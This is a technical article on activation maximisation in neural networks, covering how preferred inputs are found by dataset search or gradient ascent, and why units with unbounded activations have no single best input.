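# Activation maximisation: visualising what a network unit represents, and why unbounded activations leave it without a best input

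## Preferred inputs and the idea of a maximum

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a trained artificial neural network by choosing one output inside it and searching for the input that makes that output as large as possible. If the network processes photographs, the result is an image, which the researcher reads as a picture of what the chosen part of the network detects. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and many people now call it feature visualisation. The method assumes that some input gives the largest output, but many of the outputs people study have no maximum unless the size of the input is limited, because some other input always gives more.

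### A unit, with numbers

A unit is the smallest working part of a neural network. It takes in a list of numbers and outputs one number, its activation. The unit multiplies each input number by its own weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. The activation is f(w·x + b), where x is the input, w the weights, b the bias, f the activation function, and w·x (the "dot product") the sum of the products.

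Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights 2 and −1, bias −1, and the ReLU activation function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input (3, 1) gives 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, so the unit outputs 4. The input (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. When the output is positive, it rises with the first number and falls with the second. The inputs (2, −1) and (4, 3) also give exactly 4, so the input can't be determined from the activation alone.

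McCulloch and Pitts modelled a nerve cell in 1943 as a yes-or-no test of whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 instead output an activation value, f(Wx + b). *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (2024) traces this history up to the ReLU, which, on its account, made people even more used to treating large positive activations as the ones that matter.

A layer is a set of units that take the same numbers as input, each with its own weights and bias. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so only first-layer units receive the raw input. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines an image classifier whose input is a picture of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. The classifier is a convolutional network, which repeats the same unit at many positions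 across the picture. The set of copies is called a channel, and this network's fifth layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 activations. Activation maximisation needs only one number per input, so "unit" can also mean the average over a channel or the score for a class such as "bell pepper".

### From a cat's cortex to a network

Neuroscientists call the sight or sound that makes a nerve cell fire most its preferred, or optimal, stimulus. The best-known example was found by accident. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, using an instrument that projected small light and dark spots onto the retina. The cells did not respond to the spots. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes one cell that they recorded for nine hours, the first three or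 four without result. Then, as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959) then did this systematically in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. One of their cells responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, one degree of the visual field wide and eight degrees long. Neither a horizontal slit of the same size nor a disc of light covering the whole area to which the cell was sensitive had any effect. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and climbed quickly to a maximum. They explained this by a strip where light excites the cell, with areas on both sides where light inhibits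 it. A vertical slit falls only on the strip, whereas a disc also covers the areas beside it, and the effects cancel. A unit with positive weights down the middle of its input and negative weights on either side behaves similarly.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, extends the term "preferred stimuli" from Hubel and Wiesel's cells to the units of a network. The reasoning is the same for both. Erhan and his co-authors argued that the pattern to which a unit responds most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", though they granted that analysing single units has limitations, as it does in the brain. Networks have a large practical advantage, because anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the activation. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization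 for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) points out that nobody can do this for a living cortex.

Activation maximisation relies on a rarely stated assumption that a larger activation means more of the feature. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) disputes this, arguing that researchers impose that reading on networks and that a small activation could equally be read as closeness to a stored pattern. If that is right for a given unit, its strongest input may be the wrong one to look at.

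### Picking an input or making one

Yosinski and his co-authors describe two ways to look for a preferred input, which they call dataset-centric and network-centric. In the dataset-centric approach, researchers run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the few that activate the unit most, called dataset examples. The network-centric approach needs only the network. Researchers synthesise an image by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to increase the unit's activation.

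Dataset examples have the advantage of being real. Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), add that a collection holds diverse examples and covers the whole range of activations, so it can also show what drives a unit to half its usual peak, whereas synthesis generally gives one extreme case. People also seem to learn more from dataset examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), showed volunteers images that strongly activate a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also do so. The volunteers were right 92% of the time when guided by photographs and 82% when guided by synthesised images, compared with 50% for guessing. The test photographs came from the same collection as the guiding ones, which probably helped somewhat, though natural photographs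 are also what most users of such a network care about. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still uses dataset examples. Its prompts present the top images for a feature, with the active regions in red, and ask for the visual property that the red regions share.

It is hard to say what the chosen images have in common. In an example from Nguyen and his co-authors, a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, but the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Erhan's group had already asked how many images to keep for each unit and how to combine them. Researchers usually keep the top nine, which can all show the same thing. Yosinski's group found a channel that responded to flowers on a blanket, although its top nine images were dog faces and none contained a flower. The images they synthesised for the channel did partly show the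 response to flowers.

The collection may also not contain the image that would activate the unit most. Xiao and Kreiman recorded the activation of one output unit for all 1,431,167 ImageNet images, and the highest was 40.55. An image synthesised by their search reached 72.42. Their synthesised images produced higher activations than the best ImageNet images for the vast majority of the units they tried, across several networks.

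According to Olah's group, synthesis also helps separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, every photograph that activates it will probably include the rest of the dog, but an image that the search builds from noise need not. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) treats this argument as a belief that still needs to be tested on human viewers. Synthesis also takes less computation than searching a large dataset, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), and it works when the training images are not available.

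An unrestricted search, however, usually produces noise. Nguyen's survey shows a speckled image that a classifier labels "bell pepper", though no human would see a pepper in it. Researchers therefore restrict the search to images that look more natural, but restrictions designed by hand can introduce their own biases. With restrictions, the two methods often agree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searched for images that match a chosen direction in a network's activations. The plain search tended to produce high-frequency artefacts, but a search that randomly rotated, scaled and cropped the image after each step produced pictures consistent with the dataset examples.

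Both methods solve the same problem over different sets of inputs. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on the input x, and X for the set of inputs under consideration. The preferred input is then

x* = argmax a(x), over all x in X,

where "argmax" means the input at which a(x) is largest. For a dataset, X is a finite list, and a finite list of numbers always has a largest member (possibly a tie). The researcher who picks images can never fail to find a best one. If X is the set of all possible inputs, and it has no limits, nothing guarantees that a best one exists.

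### When there is a largest value

A function is bounded above if there is a number that its values never exceed. Any larger number is then also an upper limit, so a response that never exceeds 1 never exceeds 50 either. The smallest upper limit is the supremum. The supremum is a maximum only if the function reaches it at some finite input. The set of maximisers contains every input where this happens, and it may be empty or hold one input or many.

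Four functions of a single number t show the possibilities.

| Function | Supremum | Maximum | Set of maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: t | none | none | empty |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 1 | none | empty |
| Clipped ramp: min(1, max(0, t)) | 1 | 1 | every t from 1 upwards |
| Gaussian bump: e^(−(t − 2)²) | 1 | 1 | t = 2 only |

The straight line has no maximum, because t + 1 always gives a higher value than t. The ReLU has no maximum either, because it differs from the line only below zero.

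The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1, and it is the case most likely to mislead, because it does have a ceiling. At t = 0 its value is 0.5, at t = 5 it is 0.9933, and at t = 10 it is 0.99995. The term e^(−t) shrinks very fast but stays above zero for every finite t, so the value always falls a little short of 1. However large t is already, a larger one does slightly better. (A computer blurs this. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic 1 + e^(−t) rounds to exactly 1 from about t = 17, and from there on the computed sigmoid is flat.)

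The clipped ramp does have a maximum value, 1, but no single best input, since t = 1, t = 3 and t = 1000 all give 1. A search that ends on the flat part displays whichever input it happened to reach. Some cells in the cortex behave similarly. Hubel describes "complex" cells that respond about equally well to a line of the right orientation anywhere in their field of view. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, a review of methods for finding a cell's best stimuli, picture the general case as a ridge, where the response falls away on two sides but is the same for every stimulus along the crest.

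Only the Gaussian bump has exactly one best input. It gives 1 at t = 2, about 0.37 at t = 1 and t = 3, and about 0.02 at t = 0 and t = 4. We can therefore call t = 2 "the preferred input" without qualification, and a picture of it would show what the function responds to most.

The response of Hubel and Wiesel's cell follows a bump-shaped curve as the slit turns. But they kept the slit's size and brightness fixed, and DiMattina and Zhang note that many sensory neurons fire more and more as the contrast of the stimulus increases. The same cell's response can therefore follow a bump when one property of the stimulus changes and something closer to a straight line when another does.

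It also matters where in the network the response is measured. The units in the 2009 experiments ended in a sigmoid, but Erhan's group maximised the sum before the sigmoid, w·x + b. For a class, one can similarly maximise either the raw score or the probability the network derives from it, which cannot exceed 1. Some units have a different design. *Metric as Transform* (2024) compares the ReLU unit with one that computes exp(−‖x − w‖²), a Gaussian bump over the input space that peaks where the input x equals the stored vector w. So before searching for a real unit's preferred input, one has to know which of these four shapes its response has.

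## Finding a preferred input by gradient ascent

The search works the same way whichever of these shapes a unit's response has. It repeatedly makes small changes to the input that raise the activation, a method called gradient ascent.

### The loop

The gradient of the activation with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input value. If a pixel's slope is 3, a tiny increase in that pixel raises the activation by about three times as much. A picture of 154,587 numbers has a gradient of 154,587 numbers. The version of the search that Erhan and colleagues ran in 2009 (the colleagues were Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent) goes as follows:

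1. Freeze the network. The weights and biases stay as training left them, and only the input changes.
2. Make a starting input of random noise, with every pixel drawn independently between 0 and 1.
3. Run the input forward through the network and read off the unit's activation.
4. Work backwards from the unit to the input, layer by layer, to get the gradient.
5. Move the input a small step in the direction of the gradient.
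6. Rescale the input to a fixed overall size, the average for the images in the dataset.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Working backwards in step 4 is back-propagation, the same calculation that trains networks. Training uses it to find out how to change the weights for given inputs, and activation maximisation uses it to find out how to change the input for given weights. Many later versions drop the rescaling or replace it with some other limit on the input. What remains is the update formula, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

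x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

where x_t is the input after t steps, a is the activation and ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error.

The two-input unit from the previous section has weights 2 and −1, bias −1 and a ReLU. At the input (3, 1) it outputs 4, and the gradient with respect to the input equals the weights, (2, −1). A gradient ascent step with step size 0.1 moves the input to (3.2, 0.9) and raises the output to 6.4 − 0.9 − 1 = 4.5. Every later step also raises the output by 0.5.

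For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient changes with the input, so the search has to recompute it after every step. Erhan's group derived the gradient for a second-layer unit that takes a weighted sum of the outputs of first-layer sigmoid units. It is the sum of the first-layer units' weight patterns, each multiplied by the second-layer unit's weight on that unit and by the slope of the first-layer unit's sigmoid at the current input. A first-layer unit on the flat part of its sigmoid therefore adds almost nothing.

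The stopping rule can decide the result. Erhan's group could wait until the activation levelled off, because the rescaling kept the input from growing. Nguyen's survey also mentions stopping at a chosen activation or after a chosen number of steps, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for every picture. The two-input unit would output 54 after 100 steps and 504 after 1,000, so the number of steps alone determines the final activation. Something similar happens in real networks. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, ran the search on the class outputs of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Without any regulariser, the average activation rose from about 40 after 10 steps to about 300 after 500.

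The starting point can matter too. Gradient ascent only goes uphill, so it finds the top of whichever hill it starts on, which need not be the highest. Erhan's group tried nine random starts for each unit and was surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They suggested that either they had been lucky every time or the units' responses had something close to a single peak. The units were in the second and third layers of networks with sigmoid units, and the inputs were 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Linse's group suspects that the result does not carry over to modern classifiers, which have more layers, larger inputs and ReLUs. Nguyen's survey covers later networks, however, and still reports that different random starts often converge to similar images.

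### Which number to maximise

The loop needs a single number to push up, called the objective. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices for an image classifier.

| Objective | What the search maximises | What the picture should show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one unit's activation at one position | the pattern detected at that spot |
| Channel | the activations of all copies of a unit, taken together | the pattern detected anywhere in the picture |
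| Layer | the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer | whatever the layer as a whole responds to |
| Class score | the network's raw score for a class | the evidence for that class |
| Class probability | the score after conversion to a probability | what makes that class likelier than the others |

Olah's group made most of their pictures with the channel objective. The DeepDream images of 2015 used the layer objective, which squares the activations. A strongly active unit therefore affects the gradient more than a weakly active one, and the search exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to detect.

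In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to the classes of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. Class outputs are convenient because the training labels determine which class each output represents. In an earlier network trained without labels, researchers had needed a separate set of labelled images to find out which unit responded to a given class. Simonyan's group started from a blank image rather than from noise, and penalised large pixel values. The resulting images often combine several aspects of a class.

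They maximised the raw class score and not the probability, for a reason that people still repeat. A classifier turns its scores S into probabilities with the softmax formula,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Only the differences between scores matter. Suppose there are three classes and each has a score of 2, so that each has a probability of one third. If the score of the chosen class rises to 5 and the others stay at 2, its probability becomes 0.91. If its own score stays at 2 and the others fall to −1, its probability also becomes 0.91. Its own score could even fall to 1, provided the others fell to −2. A search that maximises the probability of "goose" may therefore produce an image that contains no more evidence for a goose than before, but less evidence for everything else. Simonyan's group tried the probability as well, and the resulting images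 were not visually prominent, which they took as confirmation.

That result fits another explanation equally well. The gradient of P_c is

∇P_c = P_c · (∇S_c − Σ_j P_j ∇S_j),

so at a noise image, where the chosen class may have a probability of one in a thousand, the steps are about a thousand times smaller than the gradients of the scores would suggest. The trouble may then be that the softmax is hard to climb, and not that the search suppresses the rival classes. Olah and his co-authors raise this possibility in *Feature Visualization*. They also tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise, and in their experience it did no better than the probability itself. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, though they leave the matter open. They agree that raw scores give better-looking pictures, and add that the problem goes away when a strong model of natural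 images restricts the search.

There is also a case for maximising the probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, perhaps even more strongly, because the animals look alike. Such an image shows what drives the hartebeest unit, but not what distinguishes it from similar units. To find that, they recommend maximising the softmax or its logarithm, applied across all the units of a layer, so that the search has to raise one unit above the rest.

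### What the plain search produces

If nothing restricts the image, the activation climbs quickly, but the picture is usually speckle, like the "bell pepper" image in the previous section. *Feature Visualization* compares it to an optical illusion for the network. Choosing the step size carefully does not help. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear as well, but the speckle dominates. Nguyen's survey calls such pictures "rubbish" or "fooling" examples.

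Part of the explanation is how networks shrink images. Many convolutions are strided, meaning that the unit moves along the picture several pixels at a time. Suppose a unit three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 4 and 6 only once. The backward pass adds one contribution to a pixel's slope each time the unit covers it, so pixels 3 and 5 get a larger slope for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. In two dimensions, some pixels get four contributions, some two and some one, which produces a checkerboard. Max-pooling has a similar effect because it keeps only the largest of a small group of activations, and the gradient flows back only to that one. A deep network contains many such steps, and each leaves its own pattern on the gradient.

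*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports a result that fits this account well. A simple version of the search on early layers of an image generator, where the gradient passes through few convolutions, gave clear pictures of geometric and colour patterns without the regularisers needed for a deeper layer. Still, Olah's group say they do not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form. Uneven slopes explain only why some pixels move faster than others, not why the unit responds to the result.

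Most researchers explain the speckle that gradient ascent produces by pointing to adversarial examples. These are real images altered so slightly that people do not notice, yet a network gives them a completely different label. One from Nguyen's survey is a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". They are made by gradient ascent on the input, as in activation maximisation, but starting from a photograph instead of noise. Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a unit takes 154,587 input numbers with weights of average size 0.01, and each number shifts by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the weighted sum. The sum then rises by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. If neighbouring pixels have to move in opposite directions, the combined shifts look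 like speckle.

Zhu and Cangelosi add that natural photographs consist mainly of smooth, slowly varying patterns, while the gradient often has large components in the fine detail. The search therefore moves quickly away from anything that looks like a photograph. The speckled image is still a valid result, since the unit responds to it more strongly than to most photographs. But the network never receives such images in ordinary use, so they are little help in understanding what the unit does there.

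### When the ReLU gives no slope

A search can also fail to move at all. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. At the input (1, 3), the two-input unit has a weighted sum of −2 and outputs 0. Small changes to the input leave the output at 0, so both slopes are zero and the update formula keeps returning the same input, even though a large enough move in the right direction would make the unit respond. In a deep network the search rarely stalls completely, because the gradient reaches the input along many paths and only those through inactive units drop out. The search still moves, but without the information from those paths.

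Linse and colleagues studied the problem with small functions whose best input is known, which they call white image problems. Every pixel lies between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and the function is largest when all pixels are white. When the function is the sum of the ReLUs of the pixels, gradient ascent turns every pixel that starts above zero white and leaves every pixel that starts below zero unchanged.

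A common alternative is the Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope s below zero. The search then reaches the white image, but pixels below zero move more slowly, taking ten times as long when s = 0.1. If the search stops early, the picture shows mostly the patterns that started above zero. The delay can be much longer in a network with many layers.

Leaky ReLUs can also create false peaks. Linse's group added a leaky ReLU of the pixel value x to a leaky ReLU of −0.2x, with s = 0.1. A white pixel (x = 1) gives 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and a black one (x = −1) gives −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The sum falls as x rises from −1 to 0, so gradient ascent turns a slightly dark pixel black and leaves it there. The final image therefore depends on the starting noise.

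Their remedy, ProxyGrad, uses different ReLU slopes in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass runs the original network, so the search measures the true activation. The backward pass uses a copy with the same weights but a leaky slope wherever a ReLU is inactive. With a backward slope of 0.1, the stalled two-input unit gets the gradient (0.2, −0.1) instead of (0, 0). Five steps of size 1 take the input from (1, 3) to (2, 2.5), where the unit outputs 0.5 and the ordinary gradient applies.

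On ResNet18, ProxyGrad reached an average class activation of about 50 after 10 steps, compared with about 40 for the ordinary search, and about 330 after 500 steps, compared with about 300. With slight blurring and small rotations to suppress the noise, ProxyGrad reached about 130 after 500 steps and the ordinary search about 100. Judged by eye, the ProxyGrad images also seemed cleaner, with more distinct shapes. Replacing the ReLUs in both passes did not work, because the resulting images tended to activate the original network less than those from the ordinary search.

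The backward slope cannot be raised indefinitely, because a large one makes the gradient that of a different network. Activations began to fall again when the slope was too high, and at 0.3 the search for the class "poncho" produced something like animal faces. Linse's group guess that these came from a part of the network that specialises in faces. The gain in activation is moderate, and the experiments cover a single pretrained classifier. They do show that the ordinary search stops short of the highest activation it could reach, so the picture it produces is not necessarily the unit's preferred input, even among the images allowed.

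### Recent uses

Most early work used convolutional networks, but the loop needs only a gradient, and by 2025 researchers were applying it to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information in every layer. Because it has no convolutional channels, Zhu and Cangelosi pick one position in the list, combine the activations at that position across all tokens, and maximise the result. They compared ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million parameters, with three convolutional classifiers. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns. One of the convolutional networks, MobileNet, tended to repeat the object many times, while the transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute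 the transformer's diffuse pictures to the way attention mixes information from the whole picture. They compared the pictures by eye and did not measure the differences.

The largest change is in what counts as a unit. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things; *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. A common explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a layer's activations to separate the features again. Write h for the list of activations in the layer. The autoencoder computes

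z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first formula (the encoder) turns h into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and the second (the decoder) computes an approximation ĥ of h from z. In the standard form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active latents, so that only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, each latent then represents one recognisable thing. Like any other unit, a latent is a weighted sum followed by an activation function, though some versions omit the activation function. To visualise a latent, researchers run the gradient back through the encoder and then through the original network to the picture.

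Flovik (2025, *SALVE*) did this for a classifier with ten classes. He trained the autoencoder on the 512 numbers that the classifier computes just before its final scores, and found that a single latent dominated each class. For the "golf ball" latent, the search started from noise, passed through rough circles and ended with objects that had a golf ball's dimpled texture. This is a fairly easy case, because a latent so close to the output and so tied to one class should give much the same picture as the class score.

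Researchers working with microscope images often do not know beforehand what a latent should look like. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images of nerve cells grown from the stem cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Dyes marked the cells' nuclei, mitochondria (which supply energy) and lysosomes (which break down waste). Park's group trained an autoencoder on the network, selected latents associated with particular mutations, and used activation maximisation to check what they represented. The synthesised images matched structures a biologist would recognise, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustering around the nucleus. They also agreed with maps of where each latent was active in real pictures, which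 the group used them to check. The images do not show that the clustering causes the disease, or that the latent responds to nothing else.

The clearest gain over dataset examples comes from an image generator. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion produce a picture by starting from random numbers and removing noise in many small steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared raw channels in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with latents of an autoencoder trained on that layer. Latent 9984 gave pictures of coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, whichever random seed they used. Its dataset examples share no object or texture, and it would be hard to guess from them alone that they share a diagonal layout. Latent 10331 gave a human figure, and its dataset examples also contain people. The raw channels were much less clear. One gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and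 fur. The search had raised that channel to 14.3, against 3 to 5 in normal operation, so low activation does not explain the unclear result.

When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise, every search ended in noise. They therefore started from an image that the model had generated while they artificially amplified the feature, so part of the final picture could come from that starting image. This seems unlikely for latent 9984, because the amplified images had no diagonal structure and the search must have added it. They judged all the pictures by eye, since the field has no accepted measure of whether people can interpret an image.

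Gradient ascent on an image changes pixels by small amounts, but a word in a prompt can only be replaced by another word, so language models need a different method. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) use the gradient only to suggest replacement words that might raise a latent's activation. Their program runs a batch of the resulting prompts through the model and keeps the best. In some rounds it takes candidate words from the model's own predictions. They tested it on sparse-autoencoder latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with prompts of ten tokens (words or parts of words). The starting prompt strongly affected the result, as Linse's group had found for images, so *ADAPT* begins with several groups of prompts and keeps them separate for a time. It found higher activations than the three earlier methods they compared it with. Prompts of a fixed length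 form a finite list, as a dataset does, so a best one exists, although no practical search can check them all.

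## Why a unit with unbounded response has no preferred input

A unit may have no best input among pictures whose pixel values are unrestricted, though it always has one among prompts of a fixed length. A proof of a few lines shows that a single ReLU unit has no best input. The argument for deep networks needs more care, because some deep units do have a best input even though every activation function inside them is unbounded.

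### A single dot-product unit

A unit a(x) = f(w·x + b) has no best input if its weights are not all zero and its activation function f is strictly increasing, as the sigmoid is. Adding the weights w to any input x* raises the weighted sum by w·w, the sum of the squared weights (also written ‖w‖²). This is positive, so x* + w gives a higher activation than x*. The ReLU is strictly increasing only above zero, but a ReLU unit has no best input either, because any input that activates it is better than one where it outputs 0. If f has no upper limit, the activation also has no finite supremum.

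For the two-input unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, ‖w‖² is 5. The unit outputs 4 for the input (3, 1). Adding the weights to that input gives (5, 0), and the output rises by 5 to 9.

Gradient ascent makes the same move in smaller steps, so each step of size 0.1 raised this unit's output by 0.5. Ascent normally slows near a maximum because the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the ReLU unit's gradient is w at every input that activates it.

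Many changes to the input also leave the unit's activation the same. The inputs (2, −1), (3, 1) and (4, 3), which all give an activation of 4, lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 5. Moving along that line in steps of (1, 2) doesn't change the activation, because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes the higher-dimensional equivalent. A unit with 154,587 inputs has 154,586 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the activation.

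The same argument covers activation functions that are not increasing. If f is the Gaussian bump e^(−t²), the unit reaches its maximum of 1 wherever w·x + b = 0, which is a plane of inputs. If f is a sine, the unit reaches its maximum on infinitely many parallel planes. Since f depends only on the weighted sum, no choice of f can give a dot-product unit with two or more input dimensions exactly one best input.

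The unit does have a preferred direction, which is that of its weights w. After t steps of size ε, the ascent has moved from its starting point x₀ to x₀ + tεw, and the starting point has less and less effect on the input's direction. From (3, 1), the two-input unit reaches (23, −9) after 100 steps and (203, −99) after 1,000. Scaled to length 1, these are (0.931, −0.364) and (0.899, −0.438), which approach the scaled weights, (0.894, −0.447). Any other starting point where the unit is active leads to the same direction. If inputs must have a fixed length, the best one points along w whatever that length is, which is why limiting the size of the input works so well for a single unit. A researcher can therefore display w as a picture, although its contrast is arbitrary.

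Suman Sapkota argues in *Metric as Transform* that activation maximisation fails for linear neurons because they "do not have finite maxima". Sapkota faded an image patch from black, through a soft blob, to white, and compared every stage with the blob. Some patches brighter than the blob had a larger dot product with it than the blob had with itself. For a unit with weights w, the input w scores ‖w‖² and the input 2w scores twice that, so a perfect match does not get the highest score.

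The mathematical claim is correct for a unit as a function of its own inputs, but the conclusion that the unit is "difficult to interpret" is less well supported. If a brighter copy of a pattern counts as more of the same pattern, little is lost, because the direction of the input still identifies the pattern. The objection is stronger when the size of the input carries information, or when the network never receives anything close to the preferred direction. The argument also covers only one unit and its direct inputs, while most researchers maximise a deep unit's activation over the pixels, several layers away.

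### Deep ReLU networks along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) is about overconfident classifiers, but its analysis is also useful here. It starts from the known fact that, once we know which ReLUs are active for a given input, the network's chain of weighted sums reduces to a single affine function, Vx + c, with fixed V and c. The same V and c hold for every input with the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. Those inputs fill a flat-sided region, called a polytope, which may extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, which is a finite number.

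The description also covers convolutions, skip connections, leaky ReLUs, and average and max pooling. So a unit's activation is a continuous function of the pixels, made up of finitely many linear pieces.

Multiplying any input x by a growing number β gives inputs βx along a ray from the origin. For a picture, this means the same image with ever higher pixel values. By Lemma 3.1 of the paper, every such ray eventually enters one region and stays there. The regions are convex, so the straight segment between any two points of a region lies inside it. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it, and because there are finitely many regions, it must reach a last one.

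From that point on, the unit's activation along the ray is a straight line in β, and the slope of this line is the ray's final slope. Hein and colleagues did not need the next result, but a short argument shows that a unit in such a network is unbounded exactly when its final slope is positive on at least one ray, and that a bounded unit has a maximum.

Half of the first part is immediate, since a line with positive slope grows without limit. For the other half, suppose the activation is unbounded. There are finitely many regions, so it must be unbounded on at least one of them. An affine function can grow without limit on a polytope only if the polytope extends to infinity in some direction d along which the function rises. So the activation grows without limit along a path in direction d from some point z in that region. The ray from the origin in direction d is parallel to this path, offset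 by z. If L is the steepest slope of any affine piece, the activations at corresponding points on the two paths differ by at most L‖z‖. The activation therefore also grows without limit along the ray.

For the second part, suppose that the activation is bounded above. On each region it is an affine function with an upper bound, so by a basic result of linear programming it reaches a maximum somewhere on the polytope. The largest of these finitely many maxima is the unit's maximum. A bounded unit in a ReLU network therefore reaches its least upper bound, unlike a sigmoid, which only approaches its own.

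The final slope in the direction x equals the activation at x of a copy of the network with all its biases set to zero. This is because multiplying the input by β has the same effect as keeping the input, dividing every bias in the network by β, and multiplying the result by β. As β grows, the divided biases approach zero. The unit is unbounded if the copy gives a positive output for at least one input.

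This makes the preferred direction a less reliable guide for a deep unit than for a single unit. The steepest ray is the best direction for the network without its biases. If a search runs far enough, its result describes that network instead of the one that was trained and is used.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, give a different proof that a ReLU network becomes a straight line along every direction. They say the same proof works for smooth relatives of the ReLU such as Swish. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on simple functions over a limited range, and outside that range the ReLU networks diverged to plus or minus infinity.

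The guarantee of a maximum does not carry over to smooth activation functions such as softplus, log(1 + e^t), which is a rounded version of the ReLU. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is the clipped ramp, whose maximum is 1. The difference softplus(x) − softplus(x − 1) keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it, so it has no maximum.

### Bounded units made from unbounded parts

It does not follow that every unit in a ReLU network is unbounded. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU units in its first layer, r₁ = max(0, x) and r₂ = max(0, −x). Their sum is |x|. A second-layer unit with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1 then computes

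max(0, 1 − r₁ − r₂) = max(0, 1 − |x|).

The graph is a tent. It is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Both layers use the ReLU, yet the unit has a maximum, and its only best input is x = 0. The test with the biases gives the same result, because without its bias the second-layer unit computes max(0, −|x|), which is 0 everywhere.

The unit is bounded because its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, and it gives them negative weights. Its weighted sum, including the bias, therefore can't exceed the bias. Whether the best input is unique depends on the first layer. If we delete r₂, the unit computes max(0, 1 − max(0, x)), which has its maximum of 1 at every x ≤ 0.

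A unit's activation can peak at a nonzero input even if it looks unbounded near the data. Let r₁ = max(0, x) and r₂ = max(0, x − 3), and let the second-layer unit output max(0, r₁ − 2r₂ + 1). From x = 0 to x = 3 its activation rises linearly from 1 to 4, as a simple ReLU unit's would. Beyond x = 3 the −2r₂ term makes the activation fall, and it reaches 0 at x = 7.

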